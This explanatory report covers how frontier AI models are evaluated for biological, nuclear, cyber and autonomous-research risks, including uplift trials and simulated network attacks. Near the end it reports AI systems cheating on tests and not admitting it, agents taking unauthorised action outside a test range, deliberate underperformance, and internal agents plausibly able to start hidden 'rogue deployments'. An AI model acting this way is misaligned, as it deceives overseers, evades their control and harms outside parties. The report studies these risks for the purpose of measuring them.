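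The VCDNP also concluded that the nuclear security community will have to do a disproportionate share of the work of reducing these risks. This conclusion is convenient for AI companies, and it isn't independent support, since the VCDNP and the Forum ran the consultations together. The underlying point about access to material is sound for groups that have to steal it, but it is less relevant to a government that already has nuclear material and lacks expertise.

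Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, get even less attention. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum's nuclear programme covers radiological threats, but its January 2026 update discusses radiation only as a result of sabotage. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another developer's model, has separate sections on biological and chemical weapons but none on nuclear or radiological ones.

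In biology, developers can usually build a test but may hesitate to publish the details, which limits the evidence available to outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reporting on such tests could draw attention to ways of misusing AI, and proposes three levels of disclosure. Epoch AI objects that many biological evaluations are so opaque that outsiders can't know what they measure, and doubts that the danger of publication fully explains the lack of detail.

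Secrecy can prevent developers from building good tests of nuclear capabilities. The Forum says that without realistic information about threats and weak points, developers struggle to identify the paths to harm, design evaluations and set meaningful thresholds. It hopes to develop nuclear evaluations that use no sensitive or classified information. These could measure general skills such as planning and combining public sources, but developers would still need people with access to classified information to help judge which scores were dangerous.

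## Trials with human participants in biology

A threat simulation assessment plays out a large part of the attack, so unlike a bottleneck assessment, it doesn't depend on experts choosing the right obstacle to test. The Frontier Model Forum considers threat simulation the most direct measure of risk widely available, though developers have used it for less time than the other methods and are still working out good practice. In cybersecurity, a model may work alone against a test network. In biology, the main worry is what a person could do with a model's help, so the assessment is usually a controlled trial that measures uplift.

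Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, so that ability and motivation differ only by chance. The people who score the results shouldn't know which group produced them (blinding), because a scorer who expects the model to help may mark borderline work generously. Researchers should also name the main outcome before the trial starts (preregistration). If a model has no effect and researchers measure 20 outcomes, they can expect one to look significant at the usual 5% level. Without preregistration, they could report only that one. The Forum recommends control groups, randomisation and, where appropriate, blinding. It is less sure about preregistration, because testers often discover flaws in a design only once they start using it.

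### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of this kind took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI's abilities in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes.

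*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared two randomly assigned groups. The 77 people in the AI group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The 76 people in the control group had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools, including search engines' AI summaries. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before the random assignment. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

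An independent statistician randomised the participants. Two coordinators who took no part in scoring collected the samples under coded identities, and the assessors received samples from both groups in mixed batches. Participants inevitably knew which group they were in.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three tasks the researchers considered the core of the sequence. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. The risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The table gives the results for each task. Its rounded figures come from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

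| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (first core task) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| Final task | 10% | 7% |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in cell culture. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059) on a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% with AI and 62.5% without) and was significant. But leaving out the others weakens the protection of randomisation, because people may have dropped out of the two groups for different reasons. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

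The researchers had not expected AI to help much here. They planned the trial assuming that it would raise success only from 53% to 58% in cell culture, but from 58.5% to 85.5% in the second core task.

Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. They added this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

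The AI group also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The estimated probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through. Still, an attacker with more than eight weeks might turn partial progress into success.

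The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, sat on the ten-person advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from all six member companies helped with design or operations. The industry stood to benefit from a reassuring result, but the funders had no authority over the design. The preregistration, blinded scoring and public analysis code also made the results difficult to influence.

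### What the trial could detect

The trial found no significant difference, but it doesn't rule out uplift. The success rate without AI was 6.6%, and the confidence interval is consistent with AI lowering it to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They assumed success rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI, which would have given a trial of this size a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues estimated that, at the success rate seen in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

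For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two groups. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% takes 7.84 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or roughly 320 people per group. That is four times as many as a doubling from 20% to 40% would require, because rare successes provide less information.

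The 2025 trial took about 24,000 scheduled participant-hours (153 × 39 × 4). A trial with 640 people on the same timetable would take about 100,000. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million in an article for METR (2026), or about $12,400 per participant. The larger trial would probably cost less than the $8 million or so that this rate implies, since Righetti says most of the costs are fixed.

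He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build and the biology benchmark LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, so money isn't the main reason trials are rare. He considers the availability of skilled staff the greater constraint. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, including piloting the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants.

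Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by measuring tasks that about half of them complete, such as cell culture. But success at one task is weaker evidence that someone could complete the whole sequence.

The trial does provide good evidence against a very large effect. Four of 77 people succeeded, which would be unlikely if the true success rate were above about 13%. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known, and their median prediction for the AI group was 27% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The virologists among them predicted 40%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16%.

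### Novices at a computer

Novices did much better with AI when all the work took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four sets that the experts had attempted.

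Participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results is unlikely to be due to one study having better models. The more likely reason is that answering a question about an experiment is easier than getting the experiment to work.

The computer study also has weaknesses that the laboratory trial avoided. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it, so the written results rest on many answers from few people. The other 47 participants typically did one programming task each. Most of the ten were staff paid by the hour with no reward for good answers, so they may not have tried as hard without AI. Some also found the questions from two of the public benchmarks online.

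Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026). The newest models at that time scored between 55% and 61% alone. Part of that gap exists because these models were newer than the ones the novices used, but the study's own comparison suggests that many users also failed to draw out the best answers their models could give. Uplift could therefore grow as people become better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

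The laboratory trial gives less support to this idea. In cell culture, participants who uploaded more images or used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed. However, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong with an experiment.

### Poor advice or unskilled hands

Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource. This fits the view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. A later analysis found that bad advice also contributed to the problem.

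*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. It concentrates on the second core task. In the first step of that task, which needed no laboratory skill, participants had to work out from supplied information which materials to use. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 completed the task. On those figures, 79% of the people with the right materials failed at the laboratory work.

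The notebooks show, however, that many of the 56 had requested several materials that happened to include the right ones, then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong materials and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. That is 41%, about twice the success rate the original figures implied.

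The true success rate for hands-on work may be lower than 41%, because people who chose the right materials may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the figure gives a rough idea of how much people might have gained from better advice. If all 60 had used the right materials and method and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. Even then, a trial of the same size would have had only about a 50% chance of finding a significant difference on a two-sided test.

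Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. The evidence is indirect because nobody used the improved advice in a laboratory.

The newest models still make similar mistakes on harder planning tasks. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark from October, asks models to produce complete plans for a common type of laboratory work. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, at 30.6%, and passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. It handled many individual steps well but lost track of constraints on the plan as a whole. Given ten attempts, Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once. An expert might recognise a sound plan among the ten, but a beginner might have to try them all in the laboratory.

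### How quickly a trial goes out of date

Most of the Active Site trial's results reflect models that were no longer state of the art when it ended. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 only on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 only on 18 August, four days before the last session. The researchers published the results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that models released since the trial seemed less prone to inventing plausible but wrong genetic sequences. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

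A null result goes out of date sooner than a positive one, because the next model may help novices even if the tested model gave no significant help. If a trial shows that a model greatly helps novices, a stronger model with the same access will probably help them at least as much. The longest-lasting result of the 2025 trial is the success rate of novices who had only the internet, a rate experts had disagreed about. Researchers still need a new control group for each trial, because the participants, staff and tasks may differ.

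The forecasters expected slow change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted a median success rate of 7% for the AI group in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Later findings from SecureBio and RAND suggest these predictions may be too low. If the forecasters are right, a trial would need about 650 people per group to detect the difference between 6.6% and 11%.

### Developers' own trials

Developers run smaller trials, which usually test planning rather than laboratory work. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In its early trials, Anthropic nevertheless found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and this contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

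Anthropic ran a more demanding trial for Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The trial gave PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise 16 hours of working time to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. The scoring scheme had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
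|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Participants with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six people who had only the internet. On average, their protocols were still far from the level Anthropic had set as notable, which was fewer than 1.8 critical failures. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

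The comparisons between models are uncertain because the groups were small. People with Opus 4.6 did worse on average than people with its predecessor, which may be chance or may reflect a shorter deadline (three days instead of four). A gap of that size could appear even if the choice of model made no difference, so the reduction of 2.3 failures with Mythos Preview is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

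Small trials can also miss rare successes. Even if none of 12 participants writes a workable protocol, the true success rate among such people could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence (0.78¹² is about 0.05). A low average score doesn't rule out this risk either, since an attacker needs only one good protocol. But a perfect protocol is only a plan, and Anthropic stresses that even experts find the procedure difficult to carry out.

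In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe with help from Mythos Preview. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The company describes no control group, so the judgment about uplift depended on the graders' opinions and on comparison with earlier models.

By September 2026, Anthropic had said it might skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. For Mythos 5.1 it reported a different exercise with a beneficial goal, in which five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using AI models. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease.

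The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Pairing biologists with skilled AI users addresses the problem that novices often get less from a model than it could provide. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model added. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task impossible without it, which is weaker evidence than a control group would provide.

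### From a trial to a risk

A trial measures how often people succeed under its own conditions. To estimate the number of successful attacks, analysts also need to know how many people could attempt one and how many would. The Frontier Model Forum describes combining these numbers with measured uplift, but says there is no agreed method for doing so. If AI raised attackers' success rate by a factor of 1.4 and the number of people who tried by 50%, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by a factor of 2.1. A laboratory trial can estimate only the change in success rate.

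Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the overall risk in a single judgment. The median forecaster initially gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's results, the 65 who took part in a second survey lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they raised it to 0.7%. The forecasters considered the trial relevant but expected risk to rise much less than laboratory success rates.

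The Active Site trial made an attack look easier than it would be because it supplied a laboratory, materials and clear goals. Participants also attempted the tasks separately rather than as one continuous process, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. The virus used was harmless and easier to produce than many dangerous ones.

A model might help an attacker choose a goal, equip a laboratory or find suppliers, but a trial that provides these things can't measure that help. Providing them raises the success rate in the groups with and without AI, but may make the difference between the groups smaller than it would be in a real attempt.

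The students could work on the tasks only during the sessions, and alone, whereas a determined attacker could work full-time for months, recruit someone with laboratory experience and learn to use the models well. The average novice also matters less than the most capable few among everyone who might try. Nine of the 153 participants completed all the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without AI. However, most people with harmful intentions may be less able or less persistent than paid volunteers from Boston's universities.

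Trained biologists might gain more from AI than novices because they can recognise bad advice. Righetti calls for laboratory trials with experts, but expects them to be much harder to run. There are fewer experts to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Torres said in May 2026 that there was still no good evidence on whether AI helps experienced biologists or highly skilled AI users more.

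### Periodic trials

The Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can run full threat simulations for every model, or that they would always learn much from them. It suggests running the simulations periodically to measure the general level of risk, then applying the results to models representative of those available. Righetti, writing for METR, proposes a trial about every six months. Between trials, developers would rely on benchmarks, using the latest trial to judge what the scores mean in practice.

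Testing several models in one trial with a shared control group can reduce the number of participants needed. At 320 people per group, testing two models would take 960 participants in one trial, compared with 1,280 in separate trials. Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models appear.

Periodic trials can calibrate benchmarks only once there are several results to compare. The Active Site trial links one generation of models to one imprecise estimate of uplift, so it can't show how much uplift rises when a model scores 10 points higher on a virology test. That would require trials with models of different ability, each with enough participants to measure the change.

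Righetti also assumes that a developer can correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a released model is more dangerous than expected, a company that runs the model on its own servers can strengthen the safeguards, but it can't do so once people have downloaded the model's weights. Righetti limits his proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible, and to periods when a few months of higher risk would be tolerable. He advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took months to develop.

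## Cyber evaluations, from single challenges to simulated networks

Realistic tests are easier to run in cybersecurity than in biology because testers can attack a copy of a vulnerable program that has the same flaw as the original, whereas a harmless virus only resembles a dangerous one. Testers can also reset a simulated network, repeat an attack under identical conditions and usually check automatically whether it worked. Active Site's biology trial with novices cost about $1.9 million. In a test published in December 2026 that used a simulated company network, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

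The people involved in an attack are harder to simulate. Most simulated networks have no security staff watching for intruders, so a successful attack doesn't show that the model could avoid detection. Simulations in which a model works alone also provide direct evidence only about autonomous attacks. Measuring help to non-experts, the other shared cyber threshold, still requires human participants.

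### Questions, challenges and benchmarks

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risks describes the methods in the table, ordered roughly from the cheapest and least realistic to the most expensive.

| Method | What the model receives | How testers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Multiple-choice or open questions about security | Share of correct answers |
| Capture the flag | A target system containing a hidden "flag", plus hacking tools | Whether the model retrieves the flag |
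| Capability benchmark | A standard set of practical tasks, such as exploiting known flaws in real software | Share of tasks completed |
| Cyber range | Access to a simulated network, and a goal | Steps completed, and whether the model reaches the goal |
| Expert red teaming | Requests and follow-up questions from security specialists | The specialists' judgment |
| Controlled trial | Requests from participants who are attempting security tasks | Difference in performance between people with and without the model |

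A model that does well on knowledge questions understands security concepts but may be unable to apply them. Explaining how a type of flaw works is much easier than finding one in an unfamiliar program. Knowledge questions are therefore mainly a quick way to identify models that need closer testing.

Capture-the-flag challenges test whether a model can find and exploit a weakness. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI says tasks in the top tier typically require at least ten years of human experience. No model could complete any of these expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

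These challenges make an attacker's job look simpler than it is. The model starts with a known goal, finding a flag that is certain to exist, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system with no usable weakness. Each challenge also tests a skill in isolation. Some challenges have published solutions that may be in a model's training data, and developers give their models different tools, so the Forum warns against comparing developers' results closely.

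Benchmarks such as CVE-Bench and CyberGym use vulnerabilities from real software, which makes their tasks more like an attacker's work. But people have already found these flaws, so a model may have read about them, and exploiting a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one.

Epoch AI found that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but the gap became clear only on newer, harder benchmarks because the ones people first used to compare the models were saturated. Some early comparisons had also used an older version of Mythos Preview that was about as capable as GPT-5.5.

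A model may also pass a test by cheating, which AISI defines as taking actions outside the scope of the task. Every model AISI has checked for this tried to cheat, and models didn't reliably admit it when asked. Finding a shortcut may take skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure, so testers need to examine how a model succeeded before they count a pass.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to link many steps into one attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

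Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps lets testers compare models that never finish, but steps differ in difficulty, so completing 22 doesn't mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to a successful attack.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

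With only ten attempts, these success rates are very uncertain. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval of 6.7% to 65.2%. Its true success rate could plausibly be as low as one in 15 or as high as two in three.

For 6 successes out of 10, the interval is 26% to 88%. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as 6 to 3 would appear about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better than the older one, or better than GPT-5.5.

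Ten attempts are more useful for showing that an attack is possible at all. Even an attacker with a 6.7% success rate per attempt would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.933¹⁰). But in these ranges, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and AISI didn't penalise actions that would have set off security alerts. A real company might detect an early failure and block the next attempt.

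AISI's ranges also begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. From its first Mythos Preview tests, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once given access. AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Experts and human participants

Expert red teamers might ask a model to help develop an exploit, then follow up on its answers. These sessions are hard to repeat, which makes it difficult to use them to compare models. But expert assessments contributed to OpenAI's conclusion in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra.

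Few researchers have published controlled trials in cybersecurity. The Forum's report lists 44 public documents on cyber evaluations from 2023 to 2025, though the list is incomplete. Eight include a cyber range and two include an uplift study. Both uplift studies come from Meta and date from 2024, so they provide little evidence about current models.

This gap matters more when a model fails to complete an attack alone than when it succeeds. If the model needs only a goal and a starting point, a beginner who can supply those may not need much expertise. But when the model fails, a person might notice that it is stuck and suggest another approach, so a failed autonomous attack doesn't show that the model would be of little use to a human attacker.

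The Forum recommends combining several tests, as it does in biology. It lists five tasks that would strongly indicate that a model has reached a shared cyber threshold if it did them much better than other available resources:

- planning an attack, for example by gathering information about a target
- discovering a previously unknown vulnerability
- developing complex malware
- gaining greater privileges and moving through a network
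- carrying out an entire attack on a hardened target

Single challenges can cover vulnerability discovery, but a test of an entire attack needs something like a range.

### Measuring ability by task length

Scores from different tests are hard to combine into one measure of progress, so AISI also estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert takes.

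To calculate it, analysts first give each task a human completion time. They run the model on every task several times, then fit a curve to its success rate against the logarithm of that time. With a logarithmic scale, going from 1 minute to 2 counts as the same increase in length as going from 4 hours to 8. A common choice is the logistic curve:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* × log₂ *t*)))

Here *P* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. The constant *a* reflects the model's overall ability, and *b* is how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. At the 50% horizon, *a* − *b* × log₂ *t* equals zero, so *t* = 2^(*a*/*b*). At the 80% horizon, it equals ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so *t* = 2^((*a* − 1.39)/*b*).

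If the best fit for a model is *a* = 6 and *b* = 1, its 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. Another model with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5 would have the same 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon would be only about 9 minutes because its success rate falls more gradually. The choice of success rate can therefore change how two models compare.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert, not how long the model works on it. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 finished a task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds that could take a human expert about 12 hours. Human time is only a rough guide to difficulty, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks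 and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. These rates imply growth of about 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold a year, respectively. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially outperformed both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

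The February estimate didn't depend on any single model, since leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. This is useful support because METR used different tasks, though software engineering and hacking draw on many of the same skills. But a trend that fits past models well can still be a poor forecast. For example, AISI's estimates became outdated within months.

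### When models finish the hardest tasks

Evaluators can estimate a model's time horizon well only if the model starts to fail on longer tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the token limit.

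If a model's success rate stays near 100%, analysts can't tell where it would fall to 80%. Curves that reach that point at 20 hours and at 200 hours might fit the results almost equally well. The model's success on shorter tasks still rules out a short horizon, so the estimate has a lower bound but no useful upper bound.

More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't solve the problem, because six tasks are a small sample of the long tasks an attacker might face. Even if a model always completed all six, that result would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 61% on similar tasks, assuming the six were a random sample (0.61⁶ is about 0.05).

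AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit partly because horizons cannot be calculated without it. Horizons lengthen with larger token budgets, so these figures measure progress under a fixed limit, not the longest attack a model could complete.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing five experts on a single 40-hour task to calibrate it would take up to 200 hours of work. AISI has instead been building harder ranges. In May 2026 it considered two ranges too few for estimating time horizons, so a harder range can show whether a model completes a particular attack but can't easily extend the trend.

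### Hardened targets in autumn 2026

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Astra improved greatly on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in other skills but barely in evasion, where it scored 52% and Sol scored 51%.

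On 1 December AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas and automated protection on its machines. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

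Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find. This makes the test more realistic, but if every model had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret, because there might have been no way in.

The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security.

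| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes out of twelve give a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100%, which is much more informative than 3 out of 10. The success rate doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, but the newer one was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

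AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI spent five months building the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Individual runs are cheap, but a range that takes months to build may stop distinguishing the best models almost immediately.

Several features made Zero Energy easier than a well-defended network. A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. A run lasting 15 hours would give a real security team time to notice the attack, and Irregular's evasion scores suggest that Astra was relatively weak at avoiding detection.

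Other features may have made the test understate the danger. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks better tools, larger budgets or a human directing the model could improve them. The simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British business networks on their own.

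Irregular and AISI appear to disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra can attack hardened targets, but they used different targets and there is no standard definition of "hardened". The error in Zero Energy's set-up may also explain part of the difference. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between networks in the range and to test models from both outside and inside the simulated network, which should show how much the extra access helped.

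AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with the released versions. They are still relevant to what future attackers could do. Haigh expects models with similar abilities and downloadable weights to appear during 2027, and people can often remove such models' safeguards.

Realistic tests can also cause harm. During a 2026 range exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against people and organisations outside the test. Evaluators who use this method therefore now have to contain the models as well as test them. AISI reported in October that it had changed the security of its evaluations and still had work to do. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which made the test safer but removed a resource that a real attacker would have.

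## Measuring autonomous research and other autonomous behaviour

Autonomy tests measure what a model can do without a person directing each step, mainly in AI research and other long tasks. Some companies also test for deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Public tests cover writing code much better than choosing what to investigate.

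### Risk before release

Someone who wants to misuse a model usually needs access to it, so a developer can do most of its misuse testing shortly before release. That may be too late to test for autonomous research and other autonomous behaviour, because the developer may already have used the model internally for months. During that time, the model can speed up work on its successor, and agents with access to the company's systems could act against the company's wishes. Filters that stop the public from asking dangerous questions don't reduce either risk.

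When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it concentrated on the models that might follow. It considered whether the model was only a small improvement on GPT-5, then used the trend in capabilities to assess the next six months of development. The forecast applied only if the trend continued.

In 2026 METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR studied the models' alignment and the companies' monitoring as well as capabilities. A model able to start such a deployment might not be inclined to, or monitors might catch it. Capability tests can't show whether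 either is true, and a model that underperforms on purpose could appear less capable than it is.

### Software and research engineering

Top models have saturated SWE-bench, which the Frontier Model Forum used in 2025 as its example of an autonomy benchmark. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) takes this as a sign that AI can automate a major component of AI research. But each SWE-bench task comes with a described problem and a hidden test, so a model never has to decide which problem is worth solving.

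Research-engineering tests are closer to actual AI research. METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, gave agents and human experts the same machine-learning problems and scored both against expert solutions. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours each, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. A company that tested only at two hours could have wrongly concluded that AI outperformed its researchers.

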